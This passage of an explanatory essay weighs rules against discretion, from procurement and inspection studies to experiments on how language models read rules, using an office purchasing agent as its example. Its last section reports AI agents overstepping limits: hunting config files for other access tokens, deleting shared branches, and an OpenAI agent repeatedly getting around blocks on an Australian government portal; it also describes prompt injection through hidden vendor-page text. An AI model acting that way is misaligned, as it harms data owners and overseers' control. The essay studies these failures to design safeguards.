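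In 1999 Montana adopted numerical limits, which deal with cases like Stanko's, but kept the standard. A later version of the Montana Legislature's *Speed restrictions* sets maximums such as 70 mph by day on ordinary highways, allows 10 mph more for overtaking, and still requires drivers to slow down when conditions such as ice call for it.

Road deaths are a poor basis for judging the experiment. The Montana Legislative Audit Division's *Montana Speed Limit Analysis* (1997) counted deaths from January to early September of each year. There were 151 in 1995, under numerical limits, then 135 in 1996 and 177 in 1997, both under the standard. Deaths fell in the standard's first year and rose 31% in its second, so it could have seemed to save lives or to endanger them, depending on which year was considered. Numbers this small also change a lot without any change in the law. Over the same months,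 deaths in South Dakota rose from 104 to 124 and then fell to 84. About half of Montana's increase between the first seven months of 1996 and the same months of 1997 came from additional deaths in crashes that killed several people. The auditors couldn't test whether speed was related to accidents because the accident database didn't record vehicle speeds.

Average speeds changed little. On rural interstates they rose from 64.5 mph in the last year of the old limit to 67.2 mph in 1997, and they had already been rising slowly in the 1980s. But a few people driving at 120 mph would barely change the average, and speed limits are mostly meant for those drivers.

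The audit is more useful on how much work enforcement takes. Patrol managers said that officers found it harder to stop someone for speeding without a numerical limit. Officers' hours in court rose 8%, from 8,320 in 1995 to 9,014 in 1996, and were on course to reach about 9,300 in 1997. This fits Korobkin's expectation that standards lead to more disputes, but the hours had also risen a little in 1995, and they included cases other than speeding.

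The auditors also described how engineers set speed limits for particular roads. The engineers measure how fast people already drive and set the limit near the speed that 85% of drivers don't exceed, so the rule is based on people's own judgement. The office could similarly set its toner ceiling at the price that 85% of past orders stayed under. This works if most drivers, or most orders, are sensible. If the agent has been overspending by $100 on every order, the new ceiling will be $100 too high.

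### Paper and toner in Punjab

These studies are about whether people obey limits. A field experiment in Pakistan instead tested whether the limits are worth having, on purchases much like those of the imaginary office. In Punjab, an officer in each government office buys ordinary goods such as printer paper, pens and toner, and a government accountant has to approve the paperwork before the vendor gets paid.

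In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) divided 600 of these officers, in 26 districts, into four groups. They gave one group more autonomy, mainly by providing more cash to spend without prior approval and limiting the documents the accountants could ask for. They offered the second group a bonus for good performance, the third both, and the fourth neither.

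Autonomy alone cut the prices that officers paid by 9%, and the goods were no worse. Prices fell more where the accountant tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonus had little effect on average. It worked only where the accountant didn't cause delays, presumably because an officer who can't get a purchase approved can't do much to earn a bonus.

Prices may have been lower because officers with autonomy spent more time on procurement, though this lowered prices only where accountants caused delays. Vendors also probably charge more when they expect to wait months for payment. Either way, the controls cost the government more in those offices than they saved.

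Aghion and Tirole's model, like the office example so far, has a principal and an agent. In Punjab there was a third party, the accountants, who were also agents and had their own reasons for being slow. Someone who approves purchases may reduce the harm a buyer can do, but may also misuse or neglect that role. The principal therefore has to compare the buyer's faults with the approver's.

Suppose the office's 1,000 orders a year average $100 each. If prior approval raised the prices it pays by about as much as autonomy lowered them in Punjab, the approvals would need to prevent roughly $9,000 of losses a year to be worthwhile, before counting the manager's time. An office whose manager answers within the hour would lose much less.

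### Which factories to inspect

Discretion can also help the people who check compliance. The environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat doesn't have enough inspectors to visit every factory often, so its officials choose where to send them. A rule could instead assign inspections at random, which would prevent officials from sparing their friends.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues arranged for a randomly chosen group of factories to get twice as many inspections as usual, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen themselves.

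Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the regulator picks its targets and used the experiment to estimate it. In the model, half of the factories get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. When simulated, inspections that the regulator targets reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This figure depends on the model being about right, but the weak effect of the random visits comes directly from the experiment.

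The regulator did this well despite having poor information. Duflo and colleagues estimate that better monitoring of emissions would reduce pollution further. The regulator's discretion was valuable because pollution was concentrated in certain factories, and even a rough idea of which ones was much better than none.

Random visits were bad at reducing pollution, but without them nobody could have known how good the officials' choices were or what they were missing. A manager who can review only 20 orders a month might therefore choose 15 that look odd and 5 at random. The 15 should catch more mistakes, while the 5 should show what kinds of mistakes occur in orders that don't look odd.

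### Managers who knew better

Giving people discretion does not always turn out so well. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants by how well they were likely to do, but managers could still hire a low scorer over a high scorer.

Introducing the test made new employees stay in the job about 15% longer. The managers who overrode it most had worse hires, even when they were choosing from similar applicants. If they had overridden it because they noticed things it missed when they met applicants, their hires should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrode the test because they were biased or mistaken.

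The firms didn't randomly assign managers to override the test, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment. It also judges hires only by how long they stay, and a manager could reasonably care about something else, such as who is pleasant to customers. But staying matters a lot in work where people leave quickly and each replacement needs training.

The managers did have private information from meeting the applicants, which the test didn't capture. But on average, they made worse decisions by using it than they would have made by ignoring it. An agent should therefore get discretion only if it has private information and can tell when that information is good enough to override the rule.

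The usual worry about discretion in public procurement is favouritism, and the evidence from Italy is mixed. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared public works just above and just below the value at which an open auction became compulsory. Below that value, officials could more easily choose which firms to invite. The same firm won more often there, but the results were no worse and may have been better on some measures.

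Baltrunaite and colleagues (2021), in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement*, studied a reform that gave Italian officials more discretion over municipal works. More contracts went to politically connected firms, and the winning firms were less productive. These effects were concentrated among lower-quality public bodies.

A firm may keep winning contracts because it is reliable or because its owner is related to the mayor, and the list of winners would look much the same either way. This may partly explain why the two papers found different results. They also measured different things, since one looked mostly at how the works turned out and the other at who won the contracts.

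The quality of the public body seems to matter across countries too. *Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (Bosio, Djankov and colleagues, 2022) compared procurement laws in 187 countries. Laws that restricted officials' discretion were associated with better outcomes only where the public sector had little capacity. Countries differ in many ways, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern in Italy.

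### When discretion paid off

The buyers in Punjab and the inspectors in Gujarat had information that a rule would have left out, and they used it mostly for their employers' benefit. The hiring managers also had extra information, but they used it badly. Some of the Italian officials may have known which firm was best and chosen another. Whether someone has useful information is therefore a separate question from whether they will put it to the right use.

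Employers can answer the second question by comparing decisions. They usually can't answer it by looking at a person's character or listening to their reasons. The hiring study was possible because firms had recorded the test's recommendation, the manager's choice and how long each employee stayed. Whenever someone makes an exception to an office's purchasing rule, the office could also record what they would have bought under the rule. After a hundred exceptions, it would have a fair idea whether the exceptions saved money.

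This comparison also has to cover the monitor. In Punjab, giving buyers more freedom helped most where the accountants were slow. In Gujarat, monitoring was at one point weak because factories chose and paid the private auditors they were required to hire to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013), an earlier experiment, found that these auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

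The limit on emissions was a precise numerical rule throughout, but it did little while the people measuring compliance had a reason to misreport it. Even a rule that anyone can apply to the facts is easy to enforce only if somebody establishes those facts honestly.

Checking afterwards can replace some control beforehand. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He measured missing money by comparing what each village said it had spent with independent engineers' estimates of the road's cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced the missing money by eight percentage points. Villagers still didn't have to wait for permission to buy each load of gravel, so the audits avoided the delays that approvals caused in Punjab.

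Audits can't undo a permanent loss, and they rely on people caring about being caught. In the villages, an official who was caught could lose money, a job or a reputation.

None of these studies varied all of the conditions at once, so we can't tell from them how much one condition makes up for another. A very good audit might have made discretion safe in the worst Italian town halls, or officials there might have found a way around the audit. The evidence is more useful for identifying where discretion is likely to fail than for deciding how much to give.

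### Which results apply to software

Some of these findings would hold whether a person or an AI agent did the buying. Prices in Punjab were high partly because vendors had to wait for payment, and slow approvals should raise prices in the same way when an AI agent places the order. Officials in Gujarat made better choices about what to inspect because they had a rough idea of where the problems were, and software with comparable information should benefit too. But even a very capable AI agent has no private information that would justify much discretion if it can't see the office's stock.

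Other findings depend on what people want. Officers in Punjab worked harder when they had more autonomy, but an AI agent probably wouldn't. The online workers who moved on yellow kept the money they saved, but an AI agent doesn't get paid. Training might still teach an agent to exploit unclear cases if doing so raised its score, but we would have to test the agent itself to find out.

Indonesia's audits also worked because officials expected them and had something to lose, unlike an AI agent. Auditing an agent's orders would still let the office find mistakes, return what it can and tighten the agent's permissions, and the results could help retrain the model. But the office shouldn't count on the prospect of an audit to change what the agent does next week.

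An AI agent could also show favouritism, though for different reasons than a person would. It might favour one vendor because of its training, because its developer has a commercial arrangement with that vendor, or because the vendor has designed its website to appeal to AI agents. As in Italy, the same supplier might win repeatedly, but that alone would not prove favouritism. The office would have to compare the supplier's prices and goods with what other vendors offered.

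Most of these results apply directly to the people who supervise AI agents. A manager who approves an agent's purchases may be as slow as the accountants in Punjab. The first price the agent suggests may anchor the manager's idea of a fair price. A manager who overrides the agent's choice of chair might be right, or might be making the same mistake as the managers who overrode the hiring test. The office can find out which by recording the chairs the agent wanted to buy, the chairs the manager bought instead and how long they lasted.

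## Do language models apply rules and standards as people do?

The 61 federal judges who had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law followed the law 52% of the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran report that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached the legally correct result every time when given the same case, under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some of the other models did.

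This gap overstates the models' advantage if some of the judges' departures were legitimate uses of discretion, as Posner and Saran allow. The models' perfect scores are also less informative under the standard than under the rule, because the legal materials pointed to one expected answer that a careful reader could work out. An office that asks its agent to pay "a fair price" usually has no such materials.

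In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had earlier tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on the war crimes appeal in which judges responded to irrelevant facts about the defendant and not to precedent. GPT-4o responded to precedent and not to those facts, as law students had, and prompting didn't make it decide like a judge. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that this is because models learn from the "official story" of law, meaning the reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives behind it. A model that learned from written reasons like those judges' would have little basis for treating a defendant's character as relevant.

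Posner asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges. In the office, though, this kind of formalism is mostly welcome, because a vendor's hard-luck story shouldn't raise the spending limit. It is less welcome when enforcing the $500 limit defeats its purpose, for example by blocking the purchase of a good-value box of toner.

### Text, purpose and justice

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared how three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, decide cases where following a legal rule conflicts with doing justice. They ran six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced law and justice, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying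 precedents affected people's decisions but hardly changed the models'. The models became somewhat less rigid when prompted to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide.

A set of five experiments on 13 models seems to point the other way. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked whether models respond only to a rule's text or also to its purpose. They used short stories in which someone might have broken a rule, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs that exists to stop pets from disturbing customers. The stories cover every combination of text and purpose, and the office has a case to match each one:

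| What the conduct violates | In the restaurant | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | A noisy pet dog | $900 worth of unneeded desk fans |
| Text only | A well-behaved guide dog | Six toner cartridges for $540 |
| Purpose only | A squawking parrot | An order from the stranger who bought an approved vendor's name |
| Neither | Lunch with a friend | $80 worth of paper from an approved vendor |

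In the main experiment, 115 people and four models rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in each story had broken the rule. The rule's text and purpose both influenced people's ratings and those of every model. Some of these stories were already on the web, so a model might have been repeating answers from its training data. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote matching stories after the models' training had ended. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new stories, which nobody had predicted, and all four models shifted in the same direction. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the models' shift.

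"Purpose" in these experiments differs from "justice" in Katz and Zamir's. A rule's purpose helps settle what the rule means, while sympathy for the person it binds usually doesn't. A model could let in the guide dog because the rule is meant to prevent noise, and still turn away a noisy dog whose owner is having a terrible week. That model would respond to purpose but not to sympathy, so the studies need not contradict each other.

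The instructions also differed. Katz and Zamir told the models which consideration to use, whereas Nunes and colleagues only asked whether someone had broken the rule. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model may take "follow the law" as an instruction to ignore justice. People who get the same instruction apparently still consider justice to some extent.

A seven-point rating can also show a mild influence that a yes-or-no answer would miss. But the difference in scale can't be the whole explanation, because Nunes and colleagues found that both text and purpose mattered in other experiments with yes-or-no answers.

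The disagreement shrinks further in the stories where text and purpose conflict. In one of the yes-or-no experiments, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, found a violation in roughly 90% or more of the cases that broke only the text and in about 20% of those that broke only the purpose. Purpose therefore had a measurable effect on its answers, but it usually followed the text. Gemini 1.5 Pro was much more evenly divided, finding violations in 54% to 70% of the text-only cases and just under half of the purpose-only ones.

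An agent that judged the office's orders as Claude 3 judged these stories would nearly always refuse the toner, and would see nothing wrong with the stranger's website about four times in five. Those are old models, and the figures will be different for current ones. The office can test its own agent by writing a dozen cases in which the list conflicts with the reason for it and asking the agent to judge them. It should also avoid telling the agent only to "stick to the list" or only to "be sensible", since Katz and Zamir's results suggest that a model may take either instruction further than a person would. With an instruction for such conflicts, such as "if the list conflicts with the reason for it, hold the order and ask", the agent doesn't have to guess how to weigh the two.

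### Hurrying a model that can't hurry

People rely more on a rule's purpose when they must answer within four seconds, and more on its text when they must wait fifteen. Nunes and colleagues added remarks about these time conditions to the stories they gave models. The remarks should make no difference to a model that answers with a single number, since it does the same amount of computing either way. They did not change the answers of GPT-4o or one of Meta's Llama models. But Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation in 70% of cases that broke only the rule's text when the prompt mentioned a fifteen-second wait, and in 54% when it mentioned a four-second limit. The remarks also changed the answers of four newer and smaller models, two in the way they change people's and two differently.

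These effects were much less stable than the effects of text and purpose, and tended to appear or disappear when the wording of the prompt changed. Still, a shopping agent reads a lot of text written by other people, and some of it urges buyers to hurry. A countdown timer on a vendor's page might lead some models to read the spending limit more loosely, but only testing would show whether it does.

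Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. Nunes and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and three showed no detectable change in how they applied rules. At higher effort, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a rule's text about an eighth less weight, and an open-weight OpenAI model also shifted towards the rule's purpose. Longer reasoning therefore probably won't fix how a model handles simple conflicts like the guide dog, although it could help with a forty-page supply contract.

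### Sensitivity to wording

A US appeals judge consulted an AI model about whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) argues against this use of models. It tested how models interpret the ordinary meaning of legal texts and found that changing the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers also had only a weak to moderate correlation with people's.

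Nunes and colleagues got much steadier results. They varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) and reversed the rating scale, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree". Across these variations, the typical correlation between a model's ratings and people's was about 0.91. However, they first averaged many answers to each story, which removes much of the variation that someone asking once would see. Their stories also include many easy cases. For example, a noisy pet dog clearly breaks a ban on dogs, and lunch with a friend clearly doesn't. Agreement on such cases, which rarely end up in court, raises the correlation.

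So wording seems to matter most in borderline cases, where the office would be relying on the agent's judgement. An easy precaution is to ask the question in two or three ways ("Is this price fair?", "Would a careful buyer refuse this price?") and send the order to a person if the answers disagree.

### One rule among fifty-seven

An agent usually works under many limits at once, and this affects how it interprets each one. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an AI's reply in a conversation broke a rule. They asked first about the rule alone, then about a ruleset that contained it. The largest ruleset had 57 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

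In one conversation, a parent asks whether a 10-year-old can take melatonin to sleep. The AI replies that it's generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without suggesting they consult a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was shown only that rule, but found no violations when it was shown all 57 rules.

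All the models that Liao and colleagues tested became less consistent as the ruleset grew, almost always because they judged a rule more leniently within a set than alone. Training the judging model for consistency and rewriting the rules more clearly both helped, but prompts that asked for structured reasoning didn't reliably do so.

An inconsistency doesn't show which answer was wrong. A model given only one rule may be too strict because it lacks a neighbouring rule that permits the conduct, but that probably doesn't explain every case. In another conversation, an AI tells someone who is "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. A model classified this advice as encouraging illegal behaviour when given only the rule against that, but described it as "encouraging safe behavior" when given all 57 rules.

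Kaplow's remedy for a rule that fits badly is to add detail, and the main drawback he considers is the work of adding it. But if a language model applies the rules, each addition may also make it more lenient about the others. An office that replaces one price ceiling with three hundred could end up with better rules that the model follows less reliably. An ordinary program that compares a price with a ceiling works just as well with three hundred ceilings as with one, so the office should put the numbers in code rather than in the agent's instructions where it can, and leave the model a short list of limits that need judgement. It could also have a model check each of those limits separately, which would take one extra call per limit.

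### What models call reasonable

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested an actual standard. They asked 500 people and 26 models for numbers that the law leaves to reasonableness, such as how many days someone may take to accept a contract with no deadline. About half of the people gave the ideal amount instead of the reasonable one. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, answered each of the 25 questions twenty times and had to give a number without any reasoning.

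Overall, the models' answers were close to people's, and Patel and colleagues write that no typical answer was wildly different. That seems generous in the case of immigration detention:

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant in order to deport them | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks someone waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a traffic stop takes | 12 | 15 |
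| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

In these examples the models favour governments and companies. Patel and colleagues didn't design the questions to detect this pattern, so it needs a proper test. The models' answers were also slightly closer to men's than to women's, and slightly closer to those of older, white and more educated people.

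In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) ran more than 10,000 simulated judgements of reasonableness. The language models reproduced patterns in how ordinary people judge, including some that depart from legal doctrine. This is useful for an office that wants its agent to understand "reasonable" as its staff do, but it may be a drawback for a lawyer who wants the agent to apply the legal test.

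The models also agreed with one another far more than people did on most questions. Nearly all of them answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. The answer may partly reflect recall, since 24 hours is a common figure in American landlord and tenant law. On immigration detention, however, the models disagreed much more than people did.

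### The same mistake a thousand times

Low variance helps anyone who has to follow a standard. If one model had judged every driver in Montana and always given the same answer, Stanko could have asked it for a lawful speed before setting out. The standard would then have been close to a rule by Kaplow's definition. But a vendor could also ask a copy of the office's model for the highest price it would judge fair, and charge that.

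*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that, in criminal sentencing, every model tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The paper presents this as a sign that models with suitable prompts could sentence more accurately. However, anyone who always gives the typical sentence will stay close to the average, whether or not the average is just.

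The cost of uniformity appears when many decisions add up. Suppose a fair price for a certain chair is $400. Human buyers judge it correctly on average, but their individual judgements have a standard deviation of $100. The model says $460 every time. The expected squared error of the average of n independent judgements is

bias² + variance/n

The average squared error of a single judgement is 10,000 for a person and 3,600 for the model, so the model is more accurate. Averaging the judgements of ten people reduces the error to 1,000, but averaging ten copies of the model leaves it at 3,600 because they all give $460. If people buy 1,000 chairs at the prices they think are fair, their errors mostly cancel and the total is around $3,000 too high or too low, while buying at the model's price means overspending by $60,000.

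A second copy of the model is therefore a poor reviewer of the first. Using a different company's model would sometimes help, though models can give very different advice. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked several models whether a party should break a contract for a better deal when it can pay damages. One model recommended breach 3.9% of the time and another effectively always. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some model families recommend breach more often and others less often.

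Because models differ this much, an office that switches from one to another may in effect change its purchasing policy without editing a word of it. Suppose the agent has ordered forty chairs and then finds them cheaper elsewhere. One model would probably honour the order, while another would cancel it and pay the fee. The office should decide which it wants, because the choice affects its reputation with vendors as well as the price of the chairs.

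Rizner and Krzus also found that models recommended breach about 9 percentage points more often, on average, when the contract fixed the damages in advance. Stating what a violation costs seems to make it look like an option with a price. An office that tells its agent "late cancellations cost us $50" might want to add that the agent should avoid them.

### What developers tell their models

Developers choose between rules and standards when they write guidance for training. In January 2026, according to press reports, Anthropic moved from a list of principles towards relying on its models' judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. This approach combines standards with rules, and keeps the rules for conduct that the company never wants. If models do become more lenient as a ruleset grows, keeping the list of prohibitions short may also help models observe them.

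OpenAI's Model Spec also mixes rules and standards. It ranks its directives by authority, so that some bind the model whatever a user asks. "Do not encourage self-harm" is fairly close to a rule, while "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" sets an aim and leaves the model to work out how to achieve it. For longer tasks, the September 2025 version requires the model to act within a scope of autonomy that it shares with the user. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it should pause for clarification or approval.

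That is a useful list of questions for the office, but it doesn't supply the answers. The office might decide, for example, that the agent may open an account with a vendor but not a line of credit, and must pause before any recurring payment. If nobody answers the questions, which side effects are "acceptable" is left to the model's judgment.

Written guidance also has to affect what the model does. Nunes and colleagues cite evidence that models' judgements about specific cases are sometimes unrelated to the general views they express. A model could agree that purpose matters more than wording and then refuse the toner. Many people are inconsistent in the same way, but this inconsistency means that a developer can't check whether its guidance works by asking the model whether it accepts it.

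Resource-rational contractualism is an account of when a model should follow a rule and when it should reconsider. It builds on contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that right conduct is what the affected people would agree to under suitable conditions. Working out such an agreement takes time and effort, even for an advanced AI system, so an agent needs substitutes that take less. One substitute is a rule, which stores the answer people would probably reach in the usual case so that the agent doesn't have to work it out again. When circumstances change enough that the stored answer may be wrong, the agent should reconsider it by imagining what the parties would now agree to or by asking them.

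The list of twelve vendors fits this description well. It records the manager's judgement of who was trustworthy on the day he or she wrote it, and one vendor's bankruptcy is a reason to look again. The agent has to notice such changes with little effort, but without being too quick to decide that something has changed. An agent whose training rewarded completed orders might find many reasons to reopen the spending limit and very few to reopen a vendor's approval. The office could allow for this by letting the agent apply a limit more strictly than it is worded whenever it has doubts, but requiring a person's agreement before the agent applies it more loosely.

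Other researchers look to law for guidance that AI companies did not have to invent. Their programme, called legal alignment, would have AI systems comply with the content of law, use lawyers' methods to interpret unclear instructions, and use legal structures such as agency as models for relations between people and AI. Nay's proposal to give an AI adviser fiduciary duties is similar. A related field studies AI agents that obey the law and policies that would require them to do so in certain settings. More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to work on it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

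Law has the advantage that legislatures and courts have already argued over its content, and it comes with an enormous number of worked examples. But the experiments on wording and on large rulesets are a problem for law-following AI. Liao and colleagues point out that such a system may have to observe thousands of rules, as in the US Code, and the models they tested were already inconsistent when given 57.

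### From described cases to unfinished tasks

In all of these experiments, the model received a story with the relevant facts already chosen, the rule quoted, and a question about whether the conduct complied. For example, the story says that Paula walks into the restaurant with a squawking parrot, so the model doesn't have to pick out that fact for itself.

A purchasing agent gets no such help. It sees a long page of products, with the name of the approved vendor's new owner in small print at the bottom. Nobody asks it whether the order still complies with the purpose of the list. The agent has to suspect that something has changed, look for the owner's name and connect it with a limit it read an hour earlier. A model could miss any of these steps and place the order, even if it judged every described case perfectly.

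A judge is given the facts, but an agent also chooses which pages to open, so it can miss an inconvenient fact by not opening one. It can also reach a bad result through steps that each look harmless. Signing an office up for three years of coffee might involve creating an account, choosing a delivery day, accepting the terms and confirming, and no single step clearly calls for asking what the office reasonably needs. Unlike a judge, the agent also has a task to finish, and if its training rewarded finishing, it has a reason to treat a doubtful case as permitted.

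The office can measure this gap. It could describe the bankrupt vendor to the agent in a paragraph and ask whether an order would be acceptable, then let the agent shop on a copy of the vendor's website with the new owner's name at the bottom. If the agent objects to the described order nine times in ten but places it on the website half the time, it usually judges the order correctly when given the facts but often misses them while shopping. Rewording the limit would then do little good. Adding a step that looks up the vendor's owner before each payment would probably help more.

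## What goes wrong when an AI agent exceeds its authority, and who bears the loss?

If a purchasing agent orders from a stranger who bought an approved vendor's name, it may have missed the small print, or it may have read it and ordered anyway. The loss is the same, but the office would need different changes to prevent another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of a permission system for the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it may be too eager, make an honest mistake, follow instructions planted by an outsider, or pursue a goal of its own.

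### Four causes of overreach

An overeager agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but does things the user wouldn't approve. In one case from Anthropic's records, a coding agent hit a login error during a task and, without asking permission, searched configuration files for other access tokens, which work like passwords for software. Such behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. A rule such as "use only the token you were given" would have covered this case. But an eager agent may find a method that nobody thought to forbid, so it also helps to have a standard such as "don't work around a barrier that somebody probably put there on purpose".

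An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far an action reaches. It might delete a shared database that it takes for a test copy, or order a pallet of paper thinking it was a box. Clearer wording does little to prevent this, because the agent already believes it is complying. It would read "Delete only test databases" as permitting the deletion. But a $500 spending limit enforced by software would probably block the pallet order, even if the agent believed it was ordering a box.

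Outsiders can plant instructions in a web page or other text that the agent reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A vendor's page might contain hidden text telling AI agents to email a staff list to confirm an order. Rewriting the office's standard offers limited protection, since the planted text may convince the agent that sending the list is a normal part of buying paper. Denying the agent access to the staff list prevents the leak even if the agent is deceived.

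If the agent has a goal of its own, tighter wording or a clearer standard won't help much, because the agent may understand the limit perfectly and look for a way past it. The office then has to rely on limits the agent can't get around. Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this behavior in practice, although it evaluates every model it releases for it.

Anthropic's defence blocks the action in all four cases, so nobody has to diagnose the cause first. The cause matters afterwards, when the office decides whether to rewrite the instructions, remove a tool or stop using the agent.

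### "Clean up old branches" and "cancel my job"

Programmers keep separate lines of work, called branches, on their own machines and on a remote server that colleagues usually share. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's system is meant to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion could not be undone, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

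The agent's error was to read "branches" as covering the shared server as well as the user's own machine. That reading isn't absurd, and the user might even have meant it. But the agent needed to be much surer before acting on it. Suppose that asking a question costs $2 of the user's time, that a wrong deletion costs H, and that p is the probability that the user meant the wider reading. Deleting without asking is worthwhile only if

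(1 − p) × H < 2

If wrongly deleting colleagues' work costs $1,000, the agent should be more than 99.8% sure before deleting it without asking. If a mistake would cost only $20, as it might for a local branch, 90% is enough. The same three or four words of instruction can therefore justify deleting a local branch without asking, but not colleagues' work.

The request "cancel my job" led to a different kind of error. A job here is a program running on a cluster, a group of computers that many people share. The agent tried to delete the running job whose name was the closest match. It understood "cancel", but a similar name is poor evidence that a job is "my job", and this one could have been a colleague's. This looks more like an honest mistake than eagerness, and a rule would fix much of the problem: the agent may cancel a job only if the cluster's records list the user as its owner. If the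 user owns several, the agent still has to ask which one.

An automated checker can also misjudge what a user has permitted. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its checker had let through, and in most of them the checker had identified the danger but accepted consent that didn't cover the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which didn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

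### The Medicare portal

In these cases the user and the agent belonged to the same organisation as the people at risk. But in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, although the government had never given it any instructions. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September gives the government's account. On 18 June, OpenAI researchers had used an internal model to research public medicine spending on the internet. A portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, repeatedly blocked the model, which found a way around the blocks. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

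The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the portal's data as non-sensitive. While the investigation was still under way, the government believed that the agent had accessed no personal information, and it had no evidence that the wider network of Services Australia, which runs the portal, had been compromised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

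Albanese's account fits overeagerness best. The agent kept to its assigned question and treated a refusal as a technical problem. A written rule to read only public files might not have been enough, since an agent can't always tell which files are public. But repeated blocks are strong evidence that somebody doesn't want it there. OpenAI has separately reported that some of its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

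### What an agent could reasonably believe

Courts have long had to decide what an instruction allows. Express authority covers what the principal has said, and implied authority covers whatever else the task reasonably needs. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a US case in which a firm's authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport, presumably because few people could have taken the jobs otherwise.

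The scope of an agent's implied authority depends heavily on what the principal has said. In the overnight-delivery example, the $100 limit ruled out spending $150. Desai and Riedl change the example so that the principal mentions no price, says that the document is urgent and must arrive by 9 a.m., and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. This time the assistant probably did have authority. The principal may regret being vague, but has to accept a reasonable agent's interpretation of the instructions.

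The same test is useful for the branches. A new employee told to clean up old branches would probably not believe this included deleting colleagues' work from a server without asking, but might well believe it if also told that the server was full and that everyone had already saved what they needed.

Who pays also depends on whether the agent acted within its authority. A human agent who did so can recover expenses from the principal, but one who spends $150 against a $100 limit may have to pay the extra $50, as Riedl and Desai explain. An AI agent has no money of its own and no fear of debt, so someone else has to cover the excess.

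### What the vendor was entitled to think

A supplier usually can't see the principal's instructions to the agent. Agency law therefore also recognises apparent authority, which depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. If a company gives someone the title of vice president of operations, with a matching business card and email signature, a supplier may rely on those signs. The company may then have to honour a large contract that it had privately told the person not to sign.

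Suppose the office gives its purchasing agent an email address at the company's domain and the signature "Head of Purchasing", and the agent signs a three-year coffee contract. The office's instructions forbid contracts longer than a month, but the coffee company never saw them. If a court applied apparent authority to software as courts do to human agents, the office would probably owe the money. The office could reduce this risk by stating in the signature that a named person must confirm any contract.

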